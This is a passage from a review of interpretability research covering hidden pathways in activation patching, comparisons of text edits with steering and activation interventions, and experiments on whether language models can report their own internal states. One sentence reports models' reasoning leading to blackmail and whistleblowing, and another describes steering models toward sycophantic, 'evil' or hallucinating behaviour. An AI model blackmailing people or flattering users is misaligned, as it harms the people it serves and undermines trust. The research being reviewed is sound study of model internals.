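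*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds a similar check into a software library for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The library flags patched states with a large Mahalanobis distance, then labels them harmless if they have little effect and pernicious if they have a large one. Liu and Chen's results suggest that this rule misses wrong-mechanism patches that stay close to natural states and mislabels genuine patches as pernicious when they have to move further to work.

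### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron at the last token, they record the range of values it takes on natural prompts that lead to a given answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run while forcing every neuron to stay within its range for the answer that the patched model gave. *Hidden-pathway contribution* (HPC) is

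HPC = max(0, m − m_c) ÷ M,

where m is the answer's lead in the patched run, m_c is its lead after clamping, and M is the median lead on natural prompts. If clamping reduces the lead from 6 to 1 and the median is 4, HPC is 1.25. The test needs only the model and natural prompts, with no knowledge of any planted pathway.

The small ReLU network shows why clamping can work better than measuring distance. A mean-difference patch moved both of the network's B states to class A. In case 1, the patch works through the silent unit u₃, and clamping u₃ to 0 returns the class to B. In case 2, the patch works through u₁, as in a natural A state, so clamping u₃ changes nothing.

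HPC also ignores changes that later layers don't use. In a synthetic network, Liu and Chen set each method's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful patches. At those thresholds, the distance measures also flagged 93% to 100% of changes that had no effect on later computation, while HPC flagged none.

In the language models, the results depended on whether individual neurons left their natural ranges. This table gives the AUROC for each task, with the first column covering the silent, hijack and distributed families:

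| Model and task | Clamping, other families | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
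| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores in the first column are not very surprising. For the silent family, clamping sets the planted units to 0, which is nearly the operation that defines the right answer. Liu and Chen therefore treat those three families as a sanity check and the in-range family as the informative test.

For in-range pathways, they also tried moving each layer's activations to a surface fitted to similar natural activations before clamping. This can remove an unnatural combination of neuron values even if each value is ordinary on its own. It helped in the Pythia models and for verb agreement in Qwen, but none of their methods reliably beat guessing on Qwen's gender task.

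The exact scores are less certain than they look in the table. They are averages over configurations, and when Liu and Chen instead pooled all the GPT-2 gender interventions, clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 for the first three families. When they reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and seed on a different processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and some scores changed by as much as 0.21. The hardware affected which directions DAS learned, even though individual runs of a network may be almost perfectly repeatable.

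### DAS finds the planted pathways

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways, it usually found them. Across models, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task depended mainly on the planted pathways for the silent, hijack and distributed families. In GPT-2, DAS produced the intended answer in about 90% of cases, and at least 90% of those successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. Someone who saw only the interchange intervention accuracy would have thought that DAS had found how GPT-2 represents gender.

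For verb agreement, the share was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2, 46% to 47% in Pythia-6.9B, and 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute the low share in GPT-2 to a strong natural signal. The percentages also depend on how strong the researchers made the pathways. They chose a strength at which going one natural standard deviation past a unit's threshold changed the difference between the answers by about 3 logits.

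In another test, DAS could not use the 32 directions in which the natural states varied most, or the direction it had learned in the unmodified model. If those directions contain the whole genuine signal, this restricted DAS should fail. On GPT-2's gender task, it still succeeded in 12% to 26% of cases for the first three families, and every success was pathway-dominated.

In the Pythia models, restricted distributed alignment search (DAS), which excludes the directions thought to carry the signal, succeeded in 16% to 24% of verb-agreement cases. Only 20% to 51% of those successes were pathway-dominated. The rest may have used part of the genuine signal that lay outside the excluded directions, so success after the exclusion is ambiguous.

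### Training patches to stay natural

The penalty with which Grant and colleagues keep patched states close to natural ones is called the counterfactual latent loss. It compares each patched state ĥ with a target h*, the average of natural states in which the hypothesised variables have the intended values:

loss = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*).

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as it. If a patch should make the subject plural while leaving a singular noun next to the verb, the target is the average state for ordinary sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun in that position.

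Grant and colleagues applied this loss only to the learned directions in their simulated layer with ten classes. They also added the original loss to DAS training on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. When given a small weight, the original loss brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy.

The method needs natural examples with the right combination of values. In the Llama experiment, the existing data contained few such examples, so the researchers generated a suitable input for every patch. In the network whose two hidden units always match, no input could provide a target with one unit on and the other off.

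The average of several natural states can also be a poor target. In the ReLU network, the average of the two natural A states falls in class B, so a patch trained only to match it would produce the wrong class. Combining the loss with the usual DAS objective, as in the Llama experiment, should make this less likely.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their loss reduces harmless and harmful shifts alike. Liu and Chen's distance results make this limitation more serious, because many of the patches that produced the right answer by the wrong mechanism were already close to natural states where the patch was applied.

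Liu and Chen instead tried penalising unnatural activations in later MLP blocks, testing this at one location in GPT-2. On the gender task, the share of ordinary DAS successes that were pathway-dominated fell from at least 98.5% to under 5% for the first three families, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. DAS could still find a direction that worked, and that direction now mostly used the model's own mechanism.

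The penalty worked much less well for restricted DAS. It made successes rarer, but 92% to 100% of the remaining ones were still pathway-dominated. The experiment also did not test whether the penalty protects ordinary DAS from in-range pathways, because even without the penalty, those pathways dominated none of ordinary DAS's successes on the gender task.

### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

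Planted pathways show which methods would detect such a pathway, but not how often training produces one, because the researchers chose the number, strength and location of the units. To look for natural examples, Liu and Chen applied HPC to the unmodified models and counted successes with a value above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural lead.

At most 0.8% of successes passed this threshold in any model and task for whole-state patches at one token, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS. No successes from restricted DAS passed it in GPT-2 or Pythia, even when the method succeeded often. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded in 24% to 33% of cases, depending on the task, when it excluded only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction. None of those 2,232 successes passed the threshold, which suggests that the genuine signal extends beyond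 the excluded directions.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 restricted DAS successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on the gender task passed the threshold under the same exclusions. All of them came from patches at the last token in layer 20, which pushed normally active neurons outside their usual ranges and did not depend on usually silent neurons. Whole-state patches at the same place produced no such cases.

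These may be natural examples of right answers reached by the wrong mechanism, but no one can switch off a known pathway to confirm this. Later layers may also react to the clamping, which would make HPC overestimate how much the answer depended on unusual activity.

The low rates elsewhere don't rule out wrong mechanisms, because the test misses some kinds. Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to successes that came through the wrong mechanism in the models with planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of them for the first three families, but at most 2.6% for the in-range family. The test could therefore miss a real model's reliance on unnatural combinations of ordinary values. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention or another position.

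### When the later computation is normal

A patch can support a false explanation even if everything after it works as usual. Sutter and colleagues give the example of a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the altered model gives the same outputs as the original on every input, and gender doesn't affect the verb through this neuron.

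A learned patch can still join this neuron to the direction that normally makes verbs plural, creating a parasite feature. If the patch moves the state by an ordinary amount, the later neurons behave as they would for a plural subject, so neither clamping them to their natural ranges nor penalizing unnatural activity in them has any effect.

The comparison Tanyel and Ayvaz propose can expose the false link between gender and number even when the mechanism is unknown. Copying the whole state from a sentence about a woman into one about a man leaves the verb singular, so the learned patch has an effect that the model itself does not produce.

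## Direct comparisons of text edits and activation changes

If an internal intervention changes only one concept, its effect on the output should resemble the effect of changing that concept in the text. Researchers can check this by trying each change separately on the same inputs, and the two effects often differ.

### Restaurant reviews as a reference

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of edited restaurant reviews built for this kind of comparison. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 real reviews to make the food, service, ambiance or noise good, bad or unmentioned, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. The reference effect is the change in a sentiment model's output between two versions of a review. An explanation method has to estimate that change from the first version alone.

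The model outputs five probabilities, one for each star rating, so an estimate can have the wrong direction, the wrong size or both. If an edit moves 0.4 of the probability from two stars to four, an estimated shift of 0.1 between the same ratings has the right direction but only a quarter of the actual size.

Two of the methods worked by removing a concept from the model's representations. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction that the classifier used, and repeats the process, ten times in these experiments. CausaLM retrains the language model itself. It adds an adversarial task, which penalises the model for keeping information about one concept, such as service, and a second task that preserves information about the concept most correlated with it. A new classifier then learns to predict ratings from the altered representation,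 and the estimated effect is

new classifier's output on the altered representation − original model's output.

These are the average errors for a BERT model, where lower is better:

| Method | Direction and size | Direction only | Size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Real review with the right labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Regression on concept labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
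| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

CausaLM beat random guesses on direction but not on size. INLP had the lowest error on direction, but its error on size was higher than that of random guesses. Its direction error was also not low on GPT-2, where it was 1.00. Finding another real review with the labels that the edited one should have did better than CausaLM on all three measures, without access to the model's interior.

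INLP and CausaLM fall short partly because they can only remove a concept, whereas many of the edits replace bad with good. Changing a review's description of the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by an average of 1.90 stars, while deleting the complaint raised it by 1.00. A method that gives one estimate for both changes must be wrong about at least one of them. The methods that looked up a similar review or used concept labels had information about which change the editor was making.

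Another problem with CausaLM is that it compares the outputs of two different models. Abraham and colleagues suspect that success on the benchmark depends on staying close to the original model, as INLP does. Retraining could change the predictions for reasons unrelated to service, and retraining a copy without the adversarial task could measure this effect.

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), Guerner, Svete and colleagues later tried a different intervention with the directions found by INLP and by LEACE, a method that hides a concept from every linear classifier. This reduced only the error on direction for LEACE and only the error on size for INLP.

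Lemberger and Saillenfest had more success in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024). They swapped a concept's old value for the new one instead of only removing the old one, and concluded that the edited representations could replace genuine text edits on CEBaB. But their classifier was linear, so it had no later layers in which an unusual representation could activate a hidden pathway.

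In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) treats removal and substitution as parts of the same operation. Reviews of bad service and reviews of good service each have their own reversible map into a shared space, where the two groups look the same. Mapping a review into this space removes the concept of service quality, and mapping it back out with the other group's map substitutes the opposite value.

There can be several ways to make the groups match, each changing individual reviews differently. Suppose the bad-service reviews have activations of 0 and 1, and the good-service reviews have 10 and 11. Sending 0 to 10 and 1 to 11 matches the groups, but so does sending 0 to 11 and 1 to 10. Saillenfest narrows the choice by assuming that changing a concept mostly shifts every activation list in the same way. Researchers can test that assumption with pairs of human-edited texts, because each pair links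 a bad-service review to its good-service counterpart.

### Writing a prompt as a change in activations

A developer can make a chatbot flatter its users by telling it to or by steering it. *Steer Like the LLM* puts both on the same scale. It takes a response that the model wrote under an instruction, runs the same response with and without the instruction in the prompt, and subtracts:

prompt's effect at a token = activations with the instruction − activations without it.

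Ordinary steering adds the same vector, αz, at every token. This reproduces the prompt only if the prompt's effect has the same direction and the same size everywhere. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed some tokens' activations a great deal and barely touched others. The paper therefore proposes

steered activations = h + α × λ(h) × z,

where h is the list of activations at a token and λ is a small learned function that decides from h how strongly to steer there.

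The paper tested this on three traits, "evil", sycophantic and hallucinating, with each method's strength set so that its responses were about as coherent as those from prompting. In Llama-3.2-3B, the prompted responses scored 91.5 for how strongly they showed the trait. Adding the usual mean-difference vector at one layer scored 28.9. A constant vector trained to imitate the prompt's activations scored 57.4, and letting the strength vary by token raised the score to 66.8.

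However, variation between tokens is only part of the explanation. When the researchers steered every layer, the trained constant vectors scored 95.8 and the token-specific version scored 92.5. Steering can evidently match a prompt's effect on behaviour without copying its pattern across tokens at each step, perhaps because later layers move the added information to the relevant tokens.

To compare the activations themselves, the paper divides the size of the mismatch between the two changes by the size of the prompt's change. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is no better than not intervening. Methods that steered one layer scored above 1 at that layer and below 1 at later layers. The token-specific method, applied at all layers, did much better. From layer 10 onward, its activations were closer to the prompt's than those from other prompts asking for the same trait in different words.

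Rewording the prompt is a reasonable baseline, but it slightly favors the steering method, which learned from a mixture of five instructions. If the instructions' effects vary independently around a common average, each typically at a distance s from it, two of them will typically be about 1.41s apart. A method that learned only the average would therefore match an instruction's effect more closely than a reworded prompt would.

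Formatting instructions were harder to imitate with steering. Phi-3-mini followed them 72.5% of the time when they were in the prompt. With one-layer steering, it followed them 29.3% of the time when the steering was trained to match the prompt's activations and 62.8% when it was trained to make the prompted responses more likely.

Im and colleagues found a similar gap between matching activations and matching outputs. They trained a small network to edit a model's activations at a middle layer, so that the model would respond as if someone had edited its input to add or remove the suggestion that the author was in the wrong. For DeepSeek, training the network to match the activations from the edited input recovered 20.4% of the difference in next-token probabilities, while training it to match the probabilities themselves recovered 47.8%. For Gemma, matching the activations could leave the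 probabilities further from the target than making no edit.

The suggestion adds tokens to the prompt, and later attention heads can read those tokens directly. In a run without them, changing the activations at the remaining tokens to match the run with the suggestion therefore leaves out some of the suggestion's influence.

### When one steered token can replace a prompt token

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out when the two methods have exactly the same effect on an attention head. A head gives each token it reads a weight and a value, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Suppose the last token of a question has weight 1 and value 2, and the rest of the context has weight 4 and value 1. The output is

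(1 × 2 + 4 × 1) ÷ 5 = 1.2.

Adding a prompt token with weight 3 and value 6 changes it to

(1 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 3 × 6) ÷ 8 = 3.

Steering can get the same result without the extra token. It has to give the last question token the combined weight of the two tokens, 4, and their average value, 5:

(4 × 5 + 4 × 1) ÷ 8 = 3.

A suitable steering vector exists if some direction in the activations changes the token's weight but not its value. The experimenter can then set the value first and use that direction to correct the weight.

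The weights depend on which token is attending, so a vector that works for one later token may not work for the next. If another token's weights were 1 for both the question token and the prompt token, the replacement would need weight 2 and value 4. Zhu and Zhu prove that the same vector works for a certain set of later states, and that outside this set the error is at most proportional to the distance from it. Adding more prompt tokens, or steering more tokens, generally makes the set smaller. Their measurements on OLMo 3 7B followed this pattern.

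The proof covers one layer and holds the other activations fixed, so it doesn't show that prompting and steering are equivalent in a whole model. It is also compatible with the theorem that almost surely no prompt produces a given steered state, since a head can give the same output for two different states.

Zhu and Zhu also tried steering only the beginning of a response. Across four models and five tasks, steering the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering the whole response, with less damage to general ability. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting a mathematical answer in a box. Steering gave stronger control than prompting over safety and over writing the answer in plain text, possibly because a plain-text instruction has to overcome the models' tendency to box their answers.

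In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. By then, "Sorry" was also part of the model's input, and Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the altered activations or the generated words sustain such effects. Starting the unsteered model's response with "Sorry" would help separate the two, much as Mishra and colleagues forced responses to begin with "Here".

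### Turning edited activations back into text

Researchers can also compare the two kinds of change by converting an edited representation back into text. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) encoded each short biography as a single list of numbers, changed the gender in that representation, and used a separate model to reconstruct a text from the result. This model generates a text, encodes it, compares the encoding with the edited representation, and revises the text.

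The main method, MiMiC, shifts and stretches the representations of one gender's biographies so that their average and spread match those of the other. Human readers judged 82% of the originally female biographies to be about men after the change, compared with 3% before. For the originally male biographies, the share judged to be about women rose from 10% to 86%.

The new texts also contained changes beyond the subject's gender. When male doctors were changed to women, their biographies often lost the title "Dr." and gained "Ms". Words such as "developer" became more common when the subject was changed to a man, and a male Florida lawyer with a general practice gained family law as a speciality when changed to a woman. Moving the representations further in the direction from one gender to the other produced stronger stereotypes, including child custody work for the same lawyer.

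Avitan and colleagues applied LEACE, which was meant to erase gender rather than reverse it, to biographies of women. The share that readers took to be about men rose from 11% to 66%, so hiding gender from a linear classifier evidently doesn't make a text gender-neutral.

Reconstruction itself introduces errors, such as changed numbers and places. Avitan and colleagues therefore also reconstructed biographies from unedited representations and used these as the baseline for measuring changes in word frequency. A profession classifier was 81.5% accurate when trained on the unedited reconstructions and 86.4% when trained on the original biographies, so reconstruction loses a fair amount of information even without an intervention.

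A readable reconstruction doesn't show that an input could produce the edited state either, because the reconstruction model generates text whatever numbers it receives. Encoding that text again and measuring the distance between the new encoding and the edited state would show how much of the state the text fails to capture.

### Keeping the random draws fixed

Random sampling also makes it harder to compare longer texts written by models. If a steered model writes a different sentence from the original model, the cause may be the steering or the random choice of tokens. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) removes this ambiguity by separating the model's scores from the randomness.

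One way to sample a token is to add a random number to every token's logit and choose the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, each token is chosen with exactly its usual probability. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 2 and "Rome" has 1, and their random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9. Paris is chosen because its total is 2.3 and Rome's is 1.9. If an intervention raises Rome's logit to 1.2 and the random numbers stay the same, Paris still has the higher total. If the intervention raises Rome's logit to 2, Rome's total becomes 2.9 and it is chosen instead.

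There may be no record of the random numbers used to generate an existing sentence, but they must have led the model to select each token in it. The algorithm draws numbers that satisfy this condition and reuses them with the altered model. The resulting counterfactual sentence depends on the assumed sampling procedure, because other procedures can have the same token probabilities but produce different counterfactuals.

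The researchers applied the method to steering, to instruction tuning, and to MEMIT, which edits a stored fact by changing weights rather than activations. They generated 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia openings for each altered model. MEMIT was the most precise of the three, but edits meant to change only the location of the Louvre or the habitat of koalas still changed these texts by an edit distance of 10–15%. Instruction tuning turned a biography of an Egyptian weightlifter into one of a squash player.

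These distances exaggerate the initial change, because one different word alters the context for every word after it. Comparing next-token probabilities on a fixed text, as Im and colleagues do, would show the intervention's own effect at each position.

For 75 sentences that originally placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. Other details changed too. One counterfactual changed the museum's founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and its founding date from 1308 to 1108. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues say such changes may be side effects of the edit or reflect associations in the model. But if the Louvre were in Rome, a different founder would be plausible, just as a candidate without a degree might have had different jobs.

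### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Many of these disagreements arise because the two manipulations changed different things. CausaLM removed an opinion about the service while the editors reversed it, and MiMiC changed a lawyer's specialities along with her gender. A researcher can check for this by measuring other concepts before and after each change, for example with a classifier for profession. If the internal intervention also changed profession, the researcher can edit the biography to change both gender and profession. If the model's output for that biography matches its output under the intervention, the extra change caused the mismatch.

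In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) altered BERT's activations at the main verb of sentences like "The skater the officers love is happy", as if the verb belonged to the clause about the officers. A verb in that clause would agree with "officers", so the change should make BERT favor "are". The result would mean little if they had changed the verb's number directly, so they found the directions to alter using only past-tense sentences, whose verbs don't show number. Altering the middle layers had the predicted effect, although every layer contained information about the clause.

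*The intervention may also have pushed activations outside their natural range.* In the relative-clause experiment, the researchers set the direction of each relevant component and made it four times as large, which could easily exceed its usual values. They found similar trends at other strengths and used random directions as a control. A stricter test is to reduce the intervention until it is no larger than the difference in activations between two ordinary texts. If the disagreement disappears, excessive strength probably caused it. If it remains, clamping the later neurons may still reveal a hidden pathway.

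Sometimes the two methods give different results because the text edit is flawed. One CEBaB pair is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" According to the labels, the edit only removes a negative opinion about the ambiance, but it reverses the reviewer's overall opinion and raises the rating from one star to five. An internal intervention that changed only ambiance should have a different effect.

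Having a second person make the same edit helps check how reliable the human reference is. CEBaB contains 176 such pairs of edits, and most pairs differ by at most one star in their ratings. If two human versions differ as much as the internal estimate differs from either, the reference is too noisy to show that the estimate is wrong.

An edit can also be too artificial to have its normal effect. Macar and colleagues tested handwritten changes to models' reasoning, which the models often ignored or soon overwrote. Resampling the reasoning instead reduced blackmail and whistleblowing by up to 100% for some targets. Someone who used the handwritten edits as the reference might have concluded that an internal intervention with a large effect overstated the influence of the reasoning.

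Finally, *the metric may favor larger effects*, as it does when DAS changes an output more than copying the whole state would. Suppose a text edit raises a score by 1, and two internal interventions raise it by 0.9 and 3. A metric that favors larger increases ranks the second intervention higher, although its effect differs from the text edit's by 2 and the first's differs by only 0.1. Scoring that difference, and reporting direction and size separately as CEBaB does, shows when an intervention overshoots the text edit's effect.

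The same issue affects claims that steering outperforms prompting. On AxBench, a benchmark that rewards responses for expressing a concept while staying fluent and relevant, token-specific steering of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.871 out of 2 and prompting scored 0.731. According to *Steer Like the LLM*, the steered responses scored higher because they expressed the concept better, but they were noticeably less relevant to the question. To test whether steering does the same thing as the prompt, one would have to weaken the steering until both express the concept equally strongly, then compare the rest of the response.

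## Claims that a model can report its own internal states

Chatbots often describe their own internal states, saying for example that they are unsure of an answer or that a question brought the sea to mind. Such a report counts as introspection only if it depends on the state it describes. A model could instead produce the same report by guessing from the conversation or by repeating what people and chatbots tend to say.

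Input edits alone can't show whether a model's report about its internal states is drawn from its activations or guessed from the text. In an ordinary run, the text determines the activations, so the two kinds of report change together. If a model reads a page about bread and then says that it is thinking about bread, anyone who saw the page could have guessed the same. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to change the activations while leaving the text as it is.

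### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report their own internal states, using a form of steering called concept injection. To obtain a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Lindsey added the vector at one layer while the model processed that question and generated its answer.

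A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and affirmed an injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excluded cases where the steering made a model talk about, say, bread, and the model then inferred from its own words that something was wrong. This happened with some injections in late layers. One answer began by denying any injection, brought up amphitheaters for no apparent reason, and then reversed itself.

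Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials across 50 concepts when the vectors were injected at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not produce more "yes" answers. Random vectors had to be larger before Opus 4.1 reported anything, and it then did so in 9 of 100 trials.

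Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without that influence passing through text the model has already written. The report must also come from a *metacognitive representation*, meaning that the network represents the fact that it has a thought about bread and doesn't merely have an impulse to say "bread". Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last requirement, namely that an impulse to say "bread" doesn't by itself answer a yes-or-no question about injections.

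Injection also puts the network in states that almost certainly no prompt produces. A success therefore shows what a model can do under such a disturbance, but the model may arrive at everyday statements about itself differently. Explaining the experiment beforehand helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual without this explanation, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

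### The same concept, pushed through the prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected. On those trials, "my activations were altered" and "something here is unusual" are always true or false together, so a high score can't show which of them the model tracks. They added a prompt-only condition, which leaves the activations alone and pushes the model toward a concept with a long list of lines such as "You are obsessed with poetry". Four of the five open models they tested often labelled these trials as injections. Their appendix gives exact figures for three models, as the share of trials each one called an injection:

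| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Concept pushed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything, so its results are little evidence for or against the claim that a model can report its own internal states. Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often with a pushy prompt and no injection as with a real injection.

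These answers are not quite as bad as they look, because the models could choose only between "injected" and "nothing", and after a page of instructions to think about poetry, "injected" is arguably the better choice. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt, but no model reliably told the two manipulations apart. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B classified 40.2% of real injections as injections and 37.6% as prompt manipulations. It classified only 17.3% of the prompt-only trials as injections, so its answers were somewhat related to what had been done, but the rates varied widely between concepts.

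The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. The researchers used the setting at which each model detected injections best, which for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80. At that depth the tokens have exchanged little information, and an injection is similar to a change in the input. The results might be better at the depth where Claude did best.

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. *Privileged access* means that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone doesn't reveal. *Second-order computation* means that the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as a representation that the model's usual state has changed. Concept injection guarantees privileged access but doesn't show whether second-order computation occurs. A simple rule that nobody would call self-monitoring could pass Lindsey's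 test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeded a certain length.

They concede that their test doesn't settle the second condition either. A model could pass by recognising some signature of injections. It could also fail despite monitoring its internal states perfectly well, if it couldn't identify where they came from.

Other experiments may not show even that a model has privileged access to its internal states. In one design, researchers sort sentences into two classes according to a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well as the model or better using only the network's initial representations of the words, before it had added any context, so success may not mean that the model knows its own activations. When they scrambled the labels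 used to define the classes, so that the classes no longer followed the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell to about the level of always guessing the more common class.

The result was similar for labels describing how strongly a model holds to a fact when the prompt contradicts it. Llama 3-70B predicted its own label, out of three, with 46% accuracy. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50%. This shows that the model's predictions needn't involve privileged access to its internal states, but not how the model made them, since the classifier learned from 450 examples and the model from 30.

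In a well-controlled experiment with a positive result, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) put preferences into GPT-4o's weights by training it to make choices for 100 imaginary people. Each person gave random importance to five attributes of, say, a flat or a refrigerator, but the training examples showed only the choices. In a separate conversation, the model's statements about how much each attribute mattered correlated at 0.54 with the importance it actually gave them, compared with 0.10 for a model without this training. Because the importance was random, the model couldn't have guessed it from common sense, so the information came from inside the model. But training may have stored a fact about each person's preferences alongside the preferences themselves, in which case the model was recalling that fact rather than observing how it made a decision.

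### Noticing without knowing what

Steering a model toward bread makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any answer, so naming the concept is weak evidence that the model recognised it. Detecting the injection is stronger evidence, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) examined detection and naming separately in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts.

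Qwen reported between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections and Llama between 4.3% and 31.7%, depending on the layer, with no false alarms in 80 control trials. Neither model named the right concept in more than 13.9% of trials at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever concept had been injected.

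In another experiment, the researchers made the model appear to acknowledge its instructions with the concept word, "Bread.", instead of "Ok." This improved its naming of the concept much more than its detection of the injection. At layer 35, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its detection rate never rose by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer. Without an injection, the stray word did not lead either model to report one. An oddity in the text therefore does not always cause a false report, although the prompt-only trials often produced one.

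Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual, then guesses what it was. They compare this to a well-known account of human introspection, in which people sense that something has happened in their minds, then make up the details.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more information about the content of an injection. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier turn of the conversation, so the injection could affect the later answer only through the stored activations from that turn. They asked the model to pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine and read its choice from a late layer. Because the answer was a digit, a bias toward saying the concept's name would not help the model choose correctly. With the best of 24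 prompts, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and never identified "cats" or "bread".

This shows that the concept was still available, but not that the model recognised it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and note that detection was at chance under the prompts that revealed most about the concept.

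The detection results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers simply asked about an injected thought, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document arguing that language models can introspect raised these probabilities to 0.8% and 39.9%. With that document, accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection was 70% when the prompt correctly described the intervention and 84% when it falsely said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights, so the model evidently could not clearly identify what had been done to it.

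### A bias toward "yes"

An injection may also push a model toward "yes" whatever the question. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing the logits of "yes" and "no". They asked the model about injected thoughts and, under the same injections, whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts toward "yes" on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999, and their average difference was −0.006 logits, indistinguishable from zero. In this model, a "yes" to the question about injections is therefore not evidence of introspection.

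Larger models pass that control but can fail subtler ones. Under one injection setting, Qwen3-235B affirmed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald found that at many layers it was as likely to report an injection into another model as one into itself. At some layers, though, it reported its own injections more often than it gave any of these false answers. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers to plain factual questions barely changed, but its answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points.

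A general push toward "yes" can't fully explain how Gemma-3-27B detects injected concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of concepts that the model detects easily and injected the difference between their vectors, in one direction and then the other. If detection came from pushing the state along a single "yes" direction, at most one of the two injections could trigger it, but both did for 23.3% of the pairs.

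### Asking where instead of whether

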